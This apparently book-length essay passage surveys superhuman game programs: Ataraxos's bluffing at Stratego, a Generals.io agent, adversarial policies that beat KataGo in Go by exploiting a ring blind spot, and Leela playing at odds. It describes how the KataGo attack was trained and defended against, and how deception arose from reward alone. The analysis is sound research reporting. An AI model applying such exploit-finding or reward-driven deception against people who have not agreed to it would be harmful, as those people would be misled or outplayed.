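Two players play Stratego on a ten-by-ten board with two lakes in the middle that no piece can enter. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows. The players take turns moving one piece, usually by one square. Moving onto an enemy piece starts a battle, in which both players reveal the pieces involved and the higher rank normally wins. Equal ranks destroy each other. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag or by leaving the opponent with no legal move.

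A few pieces break the rule about rank. The Marshal is the strongest piece, but it loses if attacked by the Spy, the weakest piece that can move. Bombs can't move, and they destroy any attacker except a Miner. The Flag can't move either, so moving a piece reveals that it is neither a Bomb nor the Flag.

In 2022, DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego by playing against itself. DeepMind (2022) explained that the methods behind AlphaZero, its program for chess and Go, do not transfer easily to a game in which a piece's identity is usually revealed only in battle. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon. Sokota and colleagues give two reasons to discount that result: most strong players had left the site, and those who remained did not know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9 against visitors at the 2023 world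 championship, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

### How Ataraxos trains

Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, which starts by playing at random and learns entirely by self-play. Plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies when information is hidden, as the poker table shows. If the bettor never bluffs, the opponent learns to fold. The bettor then learns to always bluff, the opponent learns to always call, and the bettor stops bluffing again. Each side keeps improving against the other's latest strategy, and neither settles on the right mixture.

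Ataraxos avoids this by damping its own learning. Its training penalizes it for straying from random choices and limits how much its strategy can change in one update. At the start, when the program plays badly, the penalty is heavy and the updates are large. Both shrink as play improves. The researchers compare the remaining randomness to a reserve of energy. The program stayed underdeveloped when they used up this reserve too slowly. Using it up too fast brought quick improvement at first, but the program then became predictable, lost its capacity to learn and was often easy to exploit.

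The program uses two neural networks, which are large formulas with numerical settings that training adjusts. The setup network places the 40 pieces one square at a time and learns from whether the program wins the resulting games. The move network picks a piece and a destination, and also estimates who will win. It learns only from moves that turned out much better or worse than it had estimated. Skipping the other moves made each round of training about 2.5 times faster. It also improved the final level of play, though the researchers don't yet know why.

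Samuel had to give his checkers program a list of features that might matter. The Ataraxos researchers still decided how to present the board and the history of the game to the networks, but they supplied no human games and did not specify what a good position looks like.

### How Ataraxos searches when pieces are hidden

Before each move, Ataraxos estimates what the opponent's pieces might be. A third network, the belief network, has learned from self-play games which arrangements are likely, given everything visible so far. The program samples possible arrangements and tries every legal move against them. It plays each line forward 40 moves, about 1,000 times in all, with the move network choosing for both sides. The simulated opponent can't see Ataraxos's pieces, so a bluff can succeed in these trial games as it can in the real game.

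A chess program would now play the move with the best average. Ataraxos uses the averages only to adjust the probabilities that its move network had already given to the moves, according to the formula

$$\text{new probability} \;\propto\; \left(e^{q}\,\rho^{0.002}\,\pi^{0.02}\right)^{1/0.022}$$

where *q* is the move's average result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), *π* is the probability from the move network and *ρ* is the probability under random play. It then draws its move at random from the new probabilities. Take two moves with equal values of *π* and *ρ*. If one scores 0.022 higher, its odds become *e* to 1, so the program plays it about 73 percent of the time and the other 27 percent. With a difference of 0.1, the weaker move comes up only about once in 95 times.

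When the researchers made the search ignore the move network's probabilities, the program's Elo rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, well below the 2,095 of a version with no search at all. The search made the program worse because it exploited quirks of the move network that other opponents didn't share, much like the mistake of the pennies player who settles on tails. Replacing the belief network with the assumption that the opponent plays at random lowered the rating by only about 70 points, and the margins of error overlap slightly.

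The search amounts to one extra step of training before each move, which Kubicek and colleagues note limits both the possible gain and the possible damage. In their experiments with longer training during play, the program won more than 80 percent of its Battleship games against an opponent that did no such training.

### Twenty games against the best player

Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings, longer than anyone else. In July 2025 he played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. The researchers paid him $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. They told him that the program would not adapt to his play, so any weakness he found would still be there in the next game.

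Ataraxos is superhuman at Stratego by any reasonable definition. It won 15 games against Niemeijer, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85 percent if a draw counts as half a win. If the 16 decisive games had been coin flips, a given side would win at least 15 of them only about once in 3,900 such series. The games were not really independent, because Niemeijer was learning between them, but that should have helped him. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, thought the program's inability to adapt was a large handicap. At the world championship in August, visitors won two of their 40 games against it.

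Ataraxos won by a smaller margin in Barrage Stratego, a faster version with fewer pieces. It beat Niemeijer 26 to 21 with 3 draws when it played without search, and 31 to 14 with 5 draws when it searched.

Ataraxos beat Niemeijer by playing well and revealing very little, not by reading him. Its belief network had learned only from its own games, so it estimated his pieces roughly as if he were another copy of the program. Admiral Nelson's method was the opposite, as was the way the Gemini models beat simple opponents at rock-paper-scissors.

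### What its bluffs looked like

Players said the program used some familiar bluffs less often than people do and used others that people consider far too risky. Its starting positions followed less recognizable patterns, and it put strong pieces near the front and the Flag in a back corner more often than people like. The way it moved its pieces gave few clues to what they were. Some of its gambles struck people as arrogant and disrespectful to the opponent.

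Players also said that Ataraxos seemed uncannily lucky, as it always appeared to have the right piece in the right place. This may be how a well-balanced strategy looks to an opponent. If challenging a piece and leaving it alone are equally good on average, either choice will often turn out badly, and the opponent will remember that the program had the piece it needed.

Gabriele Farina of MIT, one of the researchers, told the university's news service that people can become alarmed when their most valuable piece is exposed, but that the program does not overcorrect and so does not reveal its secrets (Infobae, *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia*, 2026). A player who hurriedly pulls back a threatened Marshal shows the opponent which piece it is. Ataraxos does not get nervous, and any habit of revealing a valuable piece would have made it lose games during training.

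### Generals.io, and what such programs cost

In Generals.io, an online strategy game, two players spread their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base, called the general. Fog of war hides everything except a player's own territory and the squares next to it. Both sides move at the same time, every half second. Players can feint toward one side and attack on the other, or send an army through the fog to take an undefended base from behind. An attentive player can draw inferences from a public scoreboard, which shows how much land and how many troops each side has.

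In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent in seven days on four GPUs. It learned without human games, and its only reward was for the final result. At first that reward gave it nothing to learn from, because two players moving at random almost never find each other's base. The researchers solved this by starting the bases a few squares apart and moving them farther apart as the agent improved.

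The finished agent ran on a laptop and came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months of public play. By 20 September 2026 it had beaten Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67. It beat the other top-rated human, shimatetsu, by 32 to 18. If those two were equally strong, the agent would do at least that well about 3 percent of the time. Ataraxos won by much wider margins. The evidence that the agent is the best player is strong, but the best people still beat it in a quarter to a third of their games.

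Straka and colleagues also found a part of the network that seemed to keep track of the enemy base. After the armies had met but before the base was visible, this part gave the most weight to the correct region, out of 64 on the map, on 32 percent of turns. Nobody had trained it to do this. The researchers caution that they haven't shown that the agent uses this information to choose its moves.

These programs are cheap to train. Ataraxos trained its two playing networks for a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs and its belief network for four days on 4 of them. Renting the chips would have cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million, at least 375 times as much. DeepNash also needed about 5.5 billion practice games, while Ataraxos needed about 160 million. The Generals.io agent used less than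 a quarter as many GPU-days as Ataraxos.

The $8,000 covers only the final training run, not the experiments that found the right settings or the time of the people who ran them. But both groups have released their code, so others will not have to repeat all of that work. A university team can now afford to train a superhuman bluffer for a new game if the team can write a fast simulator of it.

### Deception as a by-product

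Nobody showed Ataraxos a bluff or rewarded it for fooling anyone. Its only goal was to win, and bluffing won games. Whether this counts as deception matters little to the opponent, but it depends on whether deceiving someone requires an intention to make them believe something false. There is no good evidence that Ataraxos has such an intention, though it regularly produces false beliefs and benefits from them, and does so better than any person who plays the game.

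The same researchers also applied their method to Hanabi, a card game in which the players form a team and share one score. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own and can give only limited hints. Misleading a partner would lower the shared score, and the method produced excellent teammates. Teams of four reached the maximum of 25 points in 88 percent of games. This is good evidence that the misleading play in Stratego comes from how the game rewards players. It also means that removing every example of lying from a program's training material would not be enough to prevent deception if the program then practices where misleading others is rewarded. Verbal deception raises further questions, since language models learn from text in which people lie.

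Bluffing in Stratego wrongs no one, because players agree to it when they choose to play. If a program learned to bluff while bidding for a contract, the people it dealt with would not have agreed to that.

### Where self-play works

Sokota and colleagues write that their result puts practical AI within reach for many strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". That condition rules out most of what people do with one another. Ataraxos finished about 163 million games in training, which would take a person more than 18,000 years of playing day and night at an hour per game. Nobody can practice salary negotiations on that scale except against simulated employers, so Wiener's worry about war games applies here too. Straka and colleagues checked their simulator by replaying 10,000 real games, and it matched the official version on every square at every turn, but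 no comparable check exists for a negotiation or a war.

The score also has to reflect what people want. In Stratego it does, because capturing the Flag is the whole purpose of the game. Dharna and colleagues draw the same lesson from their collection of surprising successes, which came from applying powerful methods to well-specified goals. A company bargaining with a supplier wants a low price, but it also wants the supplier to stay in business and be willing to deal with it next year, and it would struggle to say how much each is worth.

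The rules also have to stay fixed, as they do in Stratego. In real life, people often invent new options, call a lawyer or leave to deal with someone else.

A less obvious condition is that Stratego has two players with directly opposed interests. In such a game, a strategy that nobody can exploit is safe against every opponent, so practice against copies of itself prepares a program well to play people. This is why Ataraxos could misjudge how Niemeijer arranged his pieces and still beat him. A program has no such protection in a mixed-motive setting, where success often depends on customs that both sides understand, and copies of a program can develop customs that people don't share. The Hanabi teams consisted entirely of copies, so their scores don't measure how well the program would cooperate with a person. Straka and colleagues have so far trained their agent only for two players, though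 Generals.io also has team games and free-for-alls.

The researchers still hope for uses beyond games. *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) reports that the system could someday help people make strategic decisions when some information is hidden. The US Office of Naval Research helped pay for the work. In RMF24's *Rywale bez szans. Sztuczna inteligencja ograła najlepszych w kolejnej grze strategicznej*, Farina insists that people must be able to judge the reasons for such a system's recommendations and then have the final say. He says there is still a long way to go.

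Judging the reasons will be hard, because good advice in these settings can be partly random. If a program recommends bluffing one time in three, the result of a single bluff doesn't show whether the advice was good. A Stratego player can find out by playing a few hundred more games, but a commander or a negotiator usually gets only one attempt.

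## Go programs that beat champions but can be beaten by amateurs

Niemeijer could try only a few ideas in his 20 games against Ataraxos, so the match could not rule out a serious weakness in the program. In Go, where programs have been far better than people for years, researchers found such a weakness by using a computer to search for it.

### From AlphaGo to KataGo

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Neighboring stones of one color form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling the last empty point next to it. Both players can see the whole board, but there are about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for a program to store a move for each one or search them all.

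In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, by four games to one in Seoul. *Domain-Level Explainability* (Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) quotes DeepMind's description of AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game as one of several winning moves that "upended hundreds of years of wisdom". Dharna and colleagues cite the move as evidence that a program trained on rewards can discover new ideas as well as reproduce known play. The move is a good candidate for outplaying in Ashby's sense, although AlphaGo also calculated far more than any person could.

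About a year later, AlphaZero learned from the rules alone to play even better. Another program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the top-ranked player, said in 2026 that beating AI in an even game is currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then tests those moves by looking ahead. Training brings the network's suggestions closer to the search's results, much as Samuel's checkers program used a slow judgment to correct a quick one. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

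### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo without requiring the program to be good at Go. In ordinary self-play, both sides improve together. This program instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When the program looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

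The attacker started by playing at random and would have lost every game to KataGo at full strength, so the researchers first matched it against an early, weak version from KataGo's published training history. Each time the attacker won often enough, they switched to a stronger version or let KataGo search more before each move.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker exploited this rule. KataGo passed while it seemed to be far ahead, and the scoring rules for computer Go then gave the attacker the win. This worked in 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, and training the attacker took 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while the result could still change, and trained a second attacker. This one used 14 percent of KataGo's training compute and found a weakness that was much harder to fix.

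### A ring of stones

The attacker first establishes a group, which KataGo surrounds with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then captures the ring, which decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent. The estimate drops sharply late in the game, often only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
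|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best people at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on a very good home computer. Extra search helps, but not enough to make KataGo safe, probably because the search relies on the network to judge the positions it reaches, and the network misjudges the kind of positions used to beat it.

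The attacker is a poor player that loses to amateurs KataGo would easily beat. An Elo rating cannot describe its strength, because Elo ratings place all players on a single scale, and the attacker is good only at beating KataGo and programs like it. Its score of 97.3 percent against KataGo would put it more than 600 points above KataGo, while its losses to amateurs would put it far below.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, studied the attacker's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would almost certainly let a professional beat anyone. Others have since used the method against several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

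KataGo is superhuman in normal games against opponents who are trying to play good Go, but it was not superhuman against Pelrine once he knew the trick. Professionals and enthusiasts had practiced with KataGo for about three years, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before.

### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

Nobody has fully explained why KataGo makes this mistake. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that a ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, then diverged sharply in a few places in the 26th. This suggests where in the network the mistake arises, but it doesn't explain why KataGo learned to make it.

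Wu suggested that the type of network might be the cause. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyzes the board by combining information from small neighborhoods. It might have learned a local method for deciding whether a group is safe, one that fails on large groups.

Self-play may also contribute to this weakness. A copy of KataGo misjudges rings in the same way as KataGo does, so it is unlikely to aim for one. In theory, idealized forms of self-play end in a strategy that nobody can exploit, but in practice a program can keep playing itself without exposing a weakness that both sides share.

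### Three attempts at a defense

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses by training new attackers against each.

KataGo's developers had introduced the first in December 2022, when they began starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions with a ring attack under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but with further training it found variants that worked. Against the December 2023 network, a retrained attacker won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI. The developers added examples of this attack to KataGo's training. Another attacker, which aimed for a larger, more oblong ring, then beat the May 2024 network in 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits.

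For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. They repeated this cycle nine times. In each round, 18 percent of KataGo's training games were against the attacker and the rest were ordinary self-play. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, but the final attacker still won 42 percent of games against it at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained a new attacker separately, using less than 5 percent of the defender's training compute. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096.

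For the third defense, the researchers tested Wu's suggestion by training a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, it played at the level of top human players, and it won two of three games against professionals. A retrained attacker beat it in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits, again with rings. This rules out convolutional networks as the only cause and makes self-play a more likely cause.

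| Defense | Defender's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. Against the undefended KataGo, the attacker won 72 percent of games even at ten million visits, about 150 times as much search as in the table. The defended versions are also harder for people to beat. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network by hand in March 2024, but in the game shown on the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, the network was playing with almost no search. His method requires more precision as search increases and is hard for people to learn.

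Still, a beginner can learn to avoid the ring from a short explanation, while KataGo kept losing to new versions of it after seeing a great many examples. It seems to have learned the examples without the general idea. New attackers also found that the December 2023 network can be made to give away two stones for no reason. The attacker that used this mistake won 91 percent of its games at 512 visits.

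There is no good evidence that anyone has fixed the weakness since. Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo twice in July 2026 with a head start, but reports of those games describe ordinary Go, so they aren't evidence of whether the ring attack still works. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually remove the weakness, but finding the attacks takes far more computation than learning to resist them, 18 times as much in their arms race.

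### A theorem about superhuman machines

The attack on KataGo depended on having a copy of it to practice against. Mehmet Ismail, of King's College London, has tried to show that access of this kind would prevent any machine from being superhuman at everything. Ismail (2022), in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, makes four assumptions about one person and one machine who play two-player games with no hidden information:

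- Superhuman Machine: the machine outperforms the person in at least one game, the person never outperforms it in any, and in every game it is able to earn at least what people earn on average.
- Access to Machine's Strategy: at every point in every game, the person can take the machine's strategy as given, much like someone who consults a chess engine during a game.
- Rationality: the person chooses whatever earns them the most against that strategy.
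- Strategic Unpredictability: the person is free to choose a different strategy from the one the machine predicts.

Any three of these can be true together, but Ismail argues that all four cannot. To prove it, he needs only one game in which the person comes out ahead, and he uses the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue. The total payoff grows as they continue, but each player would like to be the one who stops. With 20 turns, the payoffs are:

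| Who stops | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player, turn 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second player, turn 2 | 1 | 4 |
| First player, turn 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Second player, turn 4 | 3 | 6 |
| ... | ... | ... |
| First player, turn 19 | 20 | 19 |
| Second player, turn 20 | 19 | 22 |
| Nobody | 22 | 21 |

On turn 20, the second player gets 22 by stopping and 21 by continuing, and so should stop. The first player can foresee this and should stop on turn 19, to get 20 instead of 19. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to turn 1, where the first player stops and gets 2 while the second gets 1.

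Real people do much better because they don't play like this. Even in the least cooperative experiments on games of this type, they went 40 percent of the way on average, which here would be turn 8, where the two payoffs average 8.5. A machine that always stopped at once would earn less than ordinary people, so it would not be superhuman. Even if it stopped at once only a little more than three-quarters of the time, it could not average more than 7, so a superhuman machine has to continue fairly often. But a person who knows when the machine will stop can stop one turn earlier. If the machine is the first player and plans to stop on turn 9, the person can outperform it by stopping on turn 8, which gives the person 10 and the machine 7.

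Dropping any one of the assumptions removes the contradiction. A person without access must guess when the machine will stop, and an irrational person may not use the information. If the machine can predict the person, it can stop a turn before the person does.

The last step of the proof is weaker if the machine randomizes, which Ismail's definitions allow. Suppose it continues until turn 9 and from then on stops with a probability of 60 percent on each of its turns. A person who stops on turn 8 gets 10. A person who waits gets 9 if the machine stops on turn 9 and can take 12 on turn 10 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 12 = 10.2. Waiting is better, as it is on every later turn. But a person who keeps waiting will nearly always see the machine stop first and finish one point ahead. As in matching pennies, the person knows the machine's strategy but not its next move, and so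 can respond rationally and still do worse than the machine. Ismail's theorem still holds as literally defined, because it requires only that the person has some strategy that would finish ahead, such as stopping on turn 8, even though a rational person would not use it.

The Go attack illustrates the access assumption, one of the four. Wang and colleagues could not read the numerical settings of KataGo's network, but they could run it on any position they liked, and KataGo did not change its strategy in response. The attack also shows how hard the rationality assumption is to meet. Everyone who downloaded KataGo had the same access, but nobody can calculate the best reply to it. Finding a good enough reply took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor, although people could copy it once the attacker had found it.

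### Could people count on such access outside a game?

In an earlier version of the paper, *Political economy of superhuman AI* (2022), Ismail defined access as permission to read and copy the machine's source code. Reading it would not help much if the machine were a neural network, because the strategy would exist only as a mass of numbers. Andrulis and colleagues argue that current methods cannot explain such strategies even to experts in the field, and that a simplified explanation would probably lose whatever made the strategy superhuman.

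Running a copy is more useful, as the attack on KataGo shows, but the copy has to behave like the real opponent. A job applicant might be able to download the model that an employer uses to negotiate salaries, but the employer's version would have private instructions and perhaps a secret maximum salary, and the employer could replace it at any time. Foster, who worries about many people delegating to one model, describes the more likely case, in which a well-funded company practices against the model that its customers use.

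Practicing against a similar machine can partly substitute for practicing against the target. The program that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, though it had never played either before. People adapted the strategy much better than the program did, which let them beat FineArt. Finding a weakness in a public model may therefore help someone playing against a private model that shares it.

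Ismail recommends controlling machines' access to certain data about people and giving selected policymakers and researchers access to research on superhuman machines. The second measure would help inspectors find weaknesses before others do, but it would not protect an ordinary person in a negotiation. People can't count on having access to a machine's strategy unless the law or the machine's owner guarantees it. Even then, someone would have to put considerable resources into finding a strategy that beats the machine.

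### What people have learned from stronger programs

Access to a stronger machine can also make people better players. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The moves improved after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried new moves more often, and those moves became more likely to be good.

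TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player who trains with AI, disputes this in the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), arguing from the same data that AI has had a minimal effect on how well people play. The data are hard to interpret, partly because a player can score well by memorizing a program's openings without understanding them. In his second game against KataGo in 2026, Shin Jin-seo followed a standard sequence from the AI era for more than 50 moves without a mistake, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. That took great skill, but it doesn't show that he would have found the moves himself.

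Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how entangled the fights on the board are in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They used KataGo to estimate how an extra stone at a random point would change who controls each group and each disputed area. The measure links areas that tend to change together, and the total is high when one move can affect many fights at once. Professionals now play more entangled games than they did before 2016, close to the level of entanglement in games by the program Leela Zero. The increase is especially clear in the middle of the game, where memorized openings can't easily explain it.

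This is weaker evidence of improvement than the paper's title suggests. The rise began around 2008, when no program could beat a top professional on even terms, though it peaked between 2016 and 2019. Beginners' games are also more entangled than masters' games, and random play is more entangled still, so more entanglement does not mean better play. Cerioli and colleagues also found that professionals, who have learned to enter complicated positions, still make more errors as the fights accumulate.

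The clearest test of whether such programs can teach people comes from chess. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network that do not appear in human games and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters. The grandmasters first attempted positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then attempted new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. Four people are too few to show how large the benefit is or whether it would help them win games, but the study suggests that people can learn some of what such a program has learned.

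Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo suggests how much the best player has improved after a decade of practice with programs. Shin, who had studied KataGo for months, began each game with two extra stones, worth roughly 18 points. Professionals had played KataGo many times on those terms in unofficial games and never won, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's top Go player Shin Jin-seo becomes first pro to beat KataGo*. Shin lost the first game after his estimated chance of winning had passed 99 percent, then won the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. In The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Park Jung-sang, a commentator and top-ranked professional, says that without ten years of learning from AI, people would have found it hard to win even with three stones. Shin said he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two.

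## Chess with missing pieces: how far skill makes up for a weaker position

Given a head start of two stones, Shin Jin-seo beat a Go program that he could not beat on even terms. A head start might also let people win a conflict with a machine outside games. The machine could be much better at choosing moves but start with far less, since people own the power stations, the factories and the weapons. Chess gives some idea of how much of that disadvantage better play could overcome. Players of very different strength often play at odds, meaning the stronger side starts without a knight, a rook or even the queen.

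### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how big a head start an amateur needs against Stockfish 14, a chess program far stronger than any person. The blogger's rating is about 1100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, and Stockfish's is about 3549. That gap implies that titotal would win one in 1.3 million games without a head start.

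With an extra queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. When titotal had two extra bishops, each side won twice. With an extra rook, titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one, and played about 30 more before winning one. With an extra knight, titotal lost every time.

The winning method was to trade pieces. By the usual count (9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), Stockfish starts queen odds with 30 points to the human's 39. Trading off all the bishops and knights makes it 18 to 27, which raises the human's lead from 30 percent to 50 percent and leaves Stockfish fewer pieces for setting traps. An extra rook is harder to use because it starts in a corner. By the time titotal could bring it into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the lead.

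titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared people fighting a much smarter machine to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought it pointless to work out the details of a fight that the amateur could not expect to win. titotal replied that an amateur can win, given an extra queen, and that people who discovered a hostile machine early might have an even larger advantage. However intelligent the machine is, some shortage of resources will be too great for it to overcome.

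The experiment shows what Stockfish can do without a queen. Stockfish isn't good at playing that way, so the experiment doesn't show how far superior skill can make up for the missing piece.

### Why deeper search can make an engine worse

Stockfish looks for the move that does best against the best replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses to those replies, so it has little basis for choosing the one that would give a person the most trouble. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs a family of odds-playing bots on his home computers, says in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that when the engine searches deeper, it rates every move as hopeless and picks whichever would last longest against another engine.

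Kaufman's bots use Leela Chess Zero, a free program that volunteers built using AlphaZero's method. The bots differ from ordinary engines in their networks and search.

Leela's ordinary networks judged positions with missing pieces badly. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that they seemed to "hallucinate" missing bishops back onto the board and so overlooked the weak pawns those bishops would have protected. Volunteers therefore trained special networks, each on 100,000 to 500,000 games, according to Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* and another developer. In these games, a strong network started a piece down against a network that imitated human play. The two always played the same colors, so the new network learned to play a piece down with one color and to play like a human with the other.

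The special networks made a large difference. In March 2024, a bot with an ordinary network scored 3 points out of 10 at knight odds against the grandmaster David Navara. In December, a bot with a special network scored 9.5 out of 14 against Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Both matches used fast time limits.

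*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) introduced the change to the search. In an invented example, Leela is a rook down and has two possible moves. A quiet move gives it an expected score of 0.2 whatever the reply. A tricky move gives it 0.8 if the opponent plays the natural reply, but 0.05 if the opponent finds the one good answer. An ordinary search soon finds the good answer and spends most of its remaining effort there, so the tricky move's value falls toward 0.05 and Leela plays the quiet move.

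Joshi's version searches the opponent's replies normally for a small number of visits, then fixes the share of visits each reply gets. If 70 percent of those visits went to the natural reply, the search keeps choosing it 70 percent of the time, however bad it turns out to be. The tricky move is now worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.575, and Leela plays it. Leela's own moves still get the full search, so further search improves Leela's play without strengthening the simulated opponent.

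Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Searching 25 times as many positions with the ordinary method lowered the win rate from 35 to 25 percent. The new search added about 150 Elo points against people online.

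*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* also describes how the bots avoid trades, even when that means retreating to a worse square, and choose pawn structures that few people have studied. An opponent of Leela's own strength would probably punish such moves. These risks resemble Admiral Nelson's, though the bots rely on a general model of strong human players, not a model of their particular opponent.

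### Rook odds in Jerusalem

On November 29, 2025, 19 strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play Leela online. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one home computer. The organizers offered prize money so players would take the games seriously, and meeting in person ruled out cheating.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games at rook odds. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' ratings averaged 2166, so its performance rating was 2321, the rating at which a player would expect the same score against them on even terms. FIDE's master title requires 2300. Leela's performance rating may be too low, because 12 of the 17 people who played at rook odds in the first round were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often better than their ratings.

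Two people beat Leela in the first round. Both lost in the second, when they had only an extra knight. One of them, an international master (the title below grandmaster), was the highest-rated player there.

Nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97 percent, as measured by the website Lichess, which uses Stockfish to judge each move. Some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. The task was a little easier than these figures suggest, since a player who starts a rook ahead and keeps the lead will naturally score high. But Leela rarely won because of obvious blunders. It kept the position complicated and gradually reduced its disadvantage, until a serious error by its opponent made the game close and further small errors decided it.

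### What thinking time is worth

Leela does much better when people have to hurry. In 59 blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds per move, it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. The grandmasters' average rating was 2714, which gives Leela a performance rating of 2909 for that score. Leela moves quickly at either time limit, so nearly all of the difference should come from people playing better when they have more time to think.

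The bots' operator puts the difference between blitz and slow play at about 600 Elo points. If a grandmaster and Leela are evenly matched at blitz, and slow play lowers Leela's rating relative to the grandmaster's by 600 points, Leela's expected score per game falls from 0.5 to 1/(1 + 10^1.5), or about 0.03.

That estimate is rough, because it compares the world's best players with a mostly young club field. Against only the titled players in Jerusalem, Leela's performance rating was 2417, which makes the gap 492 points and the expected score nearly 0.06. The operator suggests, on weak evidence, that thinking time matters more in odds games than in ordinary chess, where its effect is usually estimated at about 500 points.

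Two sets of games from January 2025, in which Leela started without a knight, show the effect more clearly. Joel Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, played eight slow games, winning two, losing one and drawing five, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. The day after that match ended, Fabiano Caruana, the second-ranked player in the world, lost to Leela 8.5 to 0.5 at blitz.

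| Odds | Opponents | Time for the human | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Caruana | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 94% |
| Knight | Benjamin | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 44% |
| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters (average 2714) | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 75% |
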